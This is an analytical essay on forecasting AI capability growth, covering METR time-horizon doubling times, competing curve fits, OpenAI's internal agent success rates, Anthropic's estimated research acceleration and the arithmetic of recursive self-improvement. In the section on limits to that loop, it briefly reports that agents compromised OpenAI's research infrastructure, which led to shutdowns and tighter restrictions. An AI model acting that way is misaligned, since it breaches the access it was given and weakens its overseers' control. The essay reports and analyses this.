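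The human standard is also modest, since the people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AIs' results matched those predicted from the contractors' times. The 50% success rate is lenient too. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, though they have doubled at almost the same pace.

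As long as growth stays exponential, these factors change a forecast less than their size suggests. A horizon that is 5 to 18 times too long is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings too long. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI reaches the stricter standard 8 to 15 months later. If growth stops before then, AI may never reach that standard.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR first reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues, whose paper also covers OpenAI's o3 from that April, estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They noticed that o3 lay above the trend line and thought growth might have sped up in 2024. Extending the long-run trend, they estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

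In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, for a new total of 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimated times for the rest. The table gives the doubling time, in days, on each set of tasks.

| Task set | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
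|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| Revised 228 tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused its old estimates for them. The other columns show that the doubling time depends on both the starting year and the tasks. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 nearly halves the doubling time. Switching to the revised tasks shortens it by another fifth, although most of the AIs were the same. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

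METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that AI's abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

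The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. It therefore fits a pace that has been roughly steady since about 2024. The drop from seven months to 3.6 is large, but it does not show that progress sped up during 2026.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher known for forecasting AI progress, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th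 percentile of 40 hours.

Most of the forecast came down to which slope to extend. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, METR's published doubling times give these results:

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 21 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, original tasks | 27 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, revised tasks | 42 hours |
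| 109 days | Since 2024, original tasks | 64 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, revised tasks | 114 hours |

METR released the revised tasks two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so two of these rows were not available to her. Even without them, 24 hours was close to the slow end of the forecasts consistent with the data at the time.

In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In early March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval alone was consistent with Opus 4.6 being no better than Opus 4.5, or with its horizon already exceeding 24 hours.

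The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. In March, Alexander Barry showed in an analysis for METR how much the estimate depended on minor choices. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut it from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Barry also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on its real results, but its estimated horizon fell to nine hours, because a few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches further to the right before it drops to 50%.

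Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on the results behind it. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and concluded that after ten more months AI was unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks.

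That second judgement was right. If a working week means 40 hours, the best models had reached Cotra's 80th percentile by November. Going from 24 hours to 40 takes under three months at a doubling every 3.6 months, so the models probably passed the median forecast of 24 hours by about the end of August, some four months early. The modest error came from giving the long-run slope more weight than the recent one. METR's new tasks make the comparison approximate.

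### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as they supported exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

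The inflection date also implies a ceiling of twice the level reached on that date. On the original tasks, METR had put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The level at the inflection date was therefore about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The choice of scale probably explains much of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to logarithms. A curve with a three-hour ceiling that passes near the models of 2025 puts GPT-4 at well under a minute, when METR had measured about five. That error barely affects a fit in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale it is large, at more than a factor of five. The result of fitting in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on whether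 the last dozen points bend.

The paper's main argument rests on a second formula, which splits ability into two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without special training in reasoning. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the components multiply, a new one can keep the product growing while an old one flattens. Ge and colleagues prove for a simplified version that the product grows roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last component passes its inflection point, and then levels off. Aircraft speed followed a similar pattern, with jets taking over as propellers reached their limit.

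In the fitted version, the base component reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattens.

Ge and colleagues offered this forecast tentatively. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their formula had more adjustable constants than METR's. In their view, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, which curve fitting cannot predict.

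Later models soon passed the single S-curve. Its data ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, and left out Opus 4.5, which METR had put at 289 minutes in December. That estimate was too uncertain to refute a three-hour ceiling, because its interval began at 110 minutes. But 11 days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose interval, as corrected in March, begins at 5.3 hours. The revised tasks had raised the horizons of recent models, but raising the ceiling in proportion to GPT-5's increase would put it at about five hours, still no higher than the bottom of that interval. By November the best models' horizons were more than ten times the original ceiling.

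The two-component curve implies a maximum horizon of about 25 hours. It diverges from METR's seven-month trend in early July 2026, when that trend, extended from 173 minutes in November 2025, reaches a little over six hours. Both components are past their inflection points by then, so each can at most double again, and the horizon can at most quadruple. A working week is well above that limit, even if the change of tasks accounts for some of the difference.

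Growth also did not visibly slow when predicted. On 9 June 2026, three days after the predicted inflection, METR published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

### Four curves that agree about the past

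The failure of two S-curves does not prove that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the revised data. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allow ability to accelerate, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The table gives the average date each curve reaches a given horizon, with 95% intervals.

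| Shape of growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

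(Some forecasters treat 125 years as the point at which AI could take over programming altogether, which is why it appears here.)

The first three curves reach the one-month horizon within ten months of each other. Their dates for the longer horizon span more than two and a half years, and the fourth curve never reaches it. Moss concluded that the forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

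A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that the more unusual curves would fit the early years badly. Moss refitted all four curves to the whole record, and their scores were even closer together. But the longer record showed a kink at about the time reasoning models appeared, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

METR gives two reasons for preferring an exponential. For models up to March 2025, it fits much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, the kind of curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. The first reason is sound but limited. The second is weaker, because a logistic curve also looks exponential at first. METR warns that early data cannot determine the curve's ceiling. This is a good reason not to trust any particular fitted ceiling, including the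 one in the Ge paper, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

The results since then do not show which curve is right. If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours around July 2027. That is earlier than the average date for any of the four shapes, and at least a year before the range Kwa and colleagues gave. Growth may be faster than exponential, or it may be exponential with a steeper slope than Moss estimated, or the new tasks may have shifted the scale.

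### When equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's fitting method assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption. Using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, they estimated how difficult each task was for AIs in general and how that difficulty rises with the time the task takes humans.

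In Nguyen and Fithian's version, difficulty rises fairly evenly with task length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. An AI that can do three-minute tasks can therefore nearly do 30-minute ones, and going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their version on tasks that weren't used to fit it, it predicted success better than the usual method on all 12 of their measures.

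The flat stretch covers nearly four of the about 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, and the models in it date mostly from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates do not use release dates. Their method gives each AI an ability score that does not refer to time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two were almost identical, so the chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

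The problem could get worse as the tasks get longer. Nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises between week-long and year-long tasks. If there is another flat stretch, a small improvement in ability will raise the horizon sharply, and a forecaster may see an acceleration. If there is a steep stretch, the horizon will seem to hit a ceiling even though the AIs keep improving at the same rate.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has hit a wall, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because we can only measure things related to capability, and equal gains in those may reflect unequal gains in capability.

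In computer chess, the shape of the trend depends on the scale we choose. Programs gained about 45 Elo points a year for three decades, so their ratings follow a straight line. If we instead plot the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which rose by about 30% a year, the same record is exponential. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't use either to determine whether chess programs were "really" improving at a constant or a growing rate.

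Lewis's argument is a strong objection to general statements about the speed of progress, but a weaker one to forecasts of when AI will reach a stated target on a stated measure. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether an AI can do half of METR's 24-hour tasks. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to fit the trend line, and the dispute between METR and Ge shows how much that choice can change the forecast.

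### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons

The human times behind every horizon are very noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths METR estimated without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), reworked METR's data in several ways to allow for this noise, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

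If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point in the original paper. They were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise the measured horizons of all the models.

Only an error that affects long tasks differently from short ones can change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and growth has been even faster than METR reports. Barry suspects an error in the other direction, because the highest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. Correcting for it might cut the latest horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero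 to 60%. A 30% cut would remove about half a doubling from the nearly eight between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so it would hardly change the slope.

These checks all keep the list of tasks fixed. METR's January revision changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did, and moving the starting year changed it even more. The slope is therefore well measured for a particular set of tasks over a particular period, but these checks don't establish how far it applies to other work.

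### Different slopes in different fields

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons for several fields outside its own tasks. It found slower growth in self-driving but broadly similar exponential trends in the other fields, at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons grow at the same rate in every field, a field whose horizons are 100 times shorter lags by 6.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months.

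A time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts an AI's chance of success at 50%, so it may not mean much for kinds of work where length does not predict success. Nguyen and Fithian note that in METR's video tasks, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed. Later researchers found the same for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

Even within programming, the measured rate of improvement depends on the test. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the people who labelled SWE-bench had underestimated how long its easier problems take someone unfamiliar with the code, which would make growth look too fast. They also scored their longer tasks for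 messiness, based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on these and the less messy ones.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, tests directly for a change in slope. It reports that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models solve machine-learning problems without outside tools. The WeirdML V2 result is weak evidence of steady progress, because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily miss a change. Still, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose results are harder to check.

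### Did reinforcement learning raise the slope only once?

A computer can check answers to programming and mathematics problems, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Developers began using it on a large scale to train reasoning models, and this may explain why growth sped up in 2024.

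The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the January revision, argues that this boost is temporary. Horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and were now growing about tenfold a year. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' training compute.

For example, suppose a company's computing budget quadruples every year, and over two years the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50%. The budget grows 16-fold and the share grows 50-fold, so the company uses 800 times as much computing for reinforcement learning as before. Over the next two years, the share can at most double. Even if the budget keeps quadrupling, computing for reinforcement learning can grow at most 32-fold, and it grows only 16-fold if the share stays at 50%.

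Wider access to races gave women's marathon times a similar one-time boost. Ge and colleagues give a similar account of reasoning, but they expect growth to level off unless there is another breakthrough, whereas the essay predicts a return to the earlier exponential. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, AI would reach a working month in about seven months at the recent pace, in about 14 months at the old one, and never if growth levels off before then.

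The argument depends on how companies divide their computing power, which they mostly keep private, and on how much ability each additional unit of reinforcement learning adds. It also assumes that developers will not find another method they can expand as quickly. So far the slowdown has not appeared in METR's figures. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the rate the essay called temporary.

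## AI research inside AI companies: benchmark trends and success on the job

METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic checks. Work inside an AI company is less tidy. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing estimates of how well AI does this work. Its researchers hand jobs to agents, AI models that work through many steps using tools such as a code editor. In October the agents completed 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours without help from a person. A month later, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about a working week. If both figures are right, a forecast based on benchmarks may be far too early for real research.

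### OpenAI's success rates

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success also varied widely by task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

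The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the method, which OpenAI updated for the November figures. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task ended and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a third of the tasks were left out for this reason, a reported success rate of 46% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%.

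The task lengths are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that in a separate study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model estimated how long the work would take a person.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could raise or lower the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and a team delegates nothing else. If monitoring rises from 30% of the team's requests to 70%, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 63% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August.

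Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length accounts for only part of this change, because the three-hour tasks researchers delegate can still become vaguer or more ambitious over time. The success rate on those tasks could then fall even as the agents improved.

In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running an average of at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher supervising four agents has less time to help each one, so some tasks that would have succeeded with help might instead succeed without it or fail.

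### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number, and converts it into the METR time horizon it implies at 80% success. He then divides that horizon by the 80% horizon implied by a company's internal data.

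When both horizons are for the same model, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

A fixed ratio of 33 would only delay a forecast, by about a year and a half (five doublings at 3.6 months each). But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. In that case the slope is wrong as well as the level, and the delay gets longer the further ahead we forecast.

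The published success rates allow a rough check. We can fit METR's logistic curve to the two bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits:

| Success rate | Implied horizon, March | Implied horizon, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold in seven months. OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success grew somewhat more slowly, doubling about every five months. At 80% success, it hardly grew at all, as Naam says.

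The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands. If agents had succeeded at 37% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be shallower and the implied 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to under 10. Better performance on long tasks would look like lower reliability on short ones. Success rates measured directly on 10-minute and 30-minute tasks would be much better evidence.

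### Replies to Naam

One of the three replies Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may be a poor measure for this purpose. The conversion assumes that an index of benchmark scores has a stable relationship with task length, and Lewis gives reasons to doubt that steps on any such index are equal. METR's results suggest that at least one of Naam's conversions is too high. If the usual ratio of four to six holds, a 50% horizon of a working week implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, and Naam's figure for September is about three times that. The ratio of 33 looks sounder, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, close to what METR's results imply.

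Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The best models of 1 September may not have been the ones OpenAI's researchers were using, which could explain part of the 133-fold difference, but not the 33-fold difference, which comes from comparing each model with itself. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and Naam calls this irresponsible.

The last reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make an idea work that never could. Such tasks do far more damage to a horizon at 80% success than to one at 50%. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon on possible tasks, with METR's β equal to 1:

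| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20% or more | 72 minutes or less | None |

If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot exceed 80%. METR checks that its tasks can be done, so a modest share of impossible requests could account for much of Naam's ratio. That explanation would not make the agents more useful to a researcher who cannot tell in advance which requests are impossible.

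METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to each project. On METR's own programming jobs, such people took at least five times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced insider, a job that OpenAI counts as one hour might count as five hours or more for METR.

Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes on METR's tasks, so a 30-minute horizon reflects only slightly more ability than a 12-minute one. That removes a factor of 2.5 from the ratio of 33. But if OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement should have quickly raised the internal horizon past 30 minutes, and no such jump appears in Naam's data.

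### Tasks that require judgement

Reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable answers, which much of research lacks because nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgement.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

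OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews, criticising the agents' research judgement and what they called "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

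A forecaster also can't extrapolate a trend from a score of zero. Two models whose evaluation designs are all useless may still differ greatly in ability, just as two chess programs of very different strength can both lose nearly every game to the champion. METR's result is good evidence that the best models could not yet do this part of the job, but it is almost no help in predicting when they will.

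### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

If AI is already doing much of the routine work, its developers should be improving their models faster. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

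METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

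Including models from all developers lowered METR's estimate of the acceleration from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that overfitting, in which a model improves on benchmarks but not on other work, could have inflated the 1.9-fold estimate.

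The estimate also depends on where the analyst puts the break. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company's figures showed the slope rising 1.9-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold with one at the next model, Opus 4.6. A later break makes the new slope depend more on one very good model.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart as a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. This fits the data quite well, and it has different consequences for a forecast. A jump adds a fixed amount to every later score, while a steeper slope adds more each year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones, whose scores METR also plotted.

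METR was less sure about the cause, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of the speed-up. Some put it as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

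Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

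Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either.

OpenAI's data give some reason for doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar speed-up should be visible at OpenAI. Researchers' use of coding agents there had grown by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. These figures show that agent use is a poor proxy for research progress, but they do not rule out faster progress, because experiments can become larger or better chosen.

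### How AI could steepen its own slope

AI that improves AI research could create a feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement. Better models help researchers build the next generation sooner, and that generation helps them even more. For the loop to keep accelerating, each generation has to speed up research by more than the next one's extra difficulty:

time for next generation = time for last generation × (growth in research needed ÷ growth in research speed)

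Suppose one generation takes 12 months and each needs 20% more research than the last:

| Gain in research speed per generation | Next generation | The one after | The third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.1 months | 14.3 months | 15.6 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |

AI speeds up research in every row of the table, but progress accelerates only in the last row. In that row, infinitely many generations would fit into five years, though some other limit would apply first. The same arithmetic gave Stine near-infinite speeds by 1982. In computer chips, each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before, but nobody has a comparable long-run figure for the latest AI models.

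METR's estimate of 1.9 compares only one period with another, so it does not show which row is right. A self-reinforcing loop could produce that figure, but so could a single rise to a new steady pace. To identify a loop, a forecaster would need to see the slope keep rising.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same two points passes 90% by February 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even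 if the share follows that path, the last few per cent of the work may require the judgement that METR's models lacked.

### What could hold the loop back

Work that agents cannot speed up limits the total gain, just as the sequential part of a program limits the gain from extra processors. If agents do a share p of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

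If agents do half the work five times as fast, overall speed rises 1.7-fold. If they did that half instantly, overall speed would only double. If they do 80% of the work, the gain is 2.8-fold at five times the speed and would be fivefold if that work were instant. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did there in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

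Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, thinks coding agents have nevertheless helped a great deal. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, each researcher's output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried.

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can use extra code. But a reader of Kwa's note reported that easier coding let a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that case, the extra code would be worth less than the old code, and Kwa's condition would not hold.

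Computing power is another limit. An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips to run on, and OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Anthropic and METR also looked for bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding none that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Checking results also takes time. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors in AI research can be harder to find than errors in a proof, and researchers could end up spending most of their time testing a large number of plausible improvements.

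Companies may also slow the work themselves. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models further because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power used by the Astra models fell by 59% within a week, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

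## How often trends continue, slow down or speed up

People remember Concorde, the solar projections and AlphaGo because the outcomes surprised them, so these cases cannot show how often trends slow down or speed up. To find a base rate, a researcher has to collect many trends, forecast from the early part of each record and score the forecasts against the later part. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk.

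### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond assume that each technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, with random disturbances. In logarithms:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The noise is a new random shock each year with standard deviation K. This model is a random walk with drift. Its forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, starting from the latest cost.

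Shocks in this model are permanent, so if costs fall unusually far one year, the forecast for every later year drops by the same percentage. A line fitted through all the points treats an unusual year as a temporary deviation. Whipp and Ward fitted such lines, which is why their line for the women's marathon ended up ten minutes faster than the actual record.

To estimate the drift from m yearly changes, the forecaster subtracts the first log cost from the last and divides by m. The variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is then

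K² × (τ + τ²/m)

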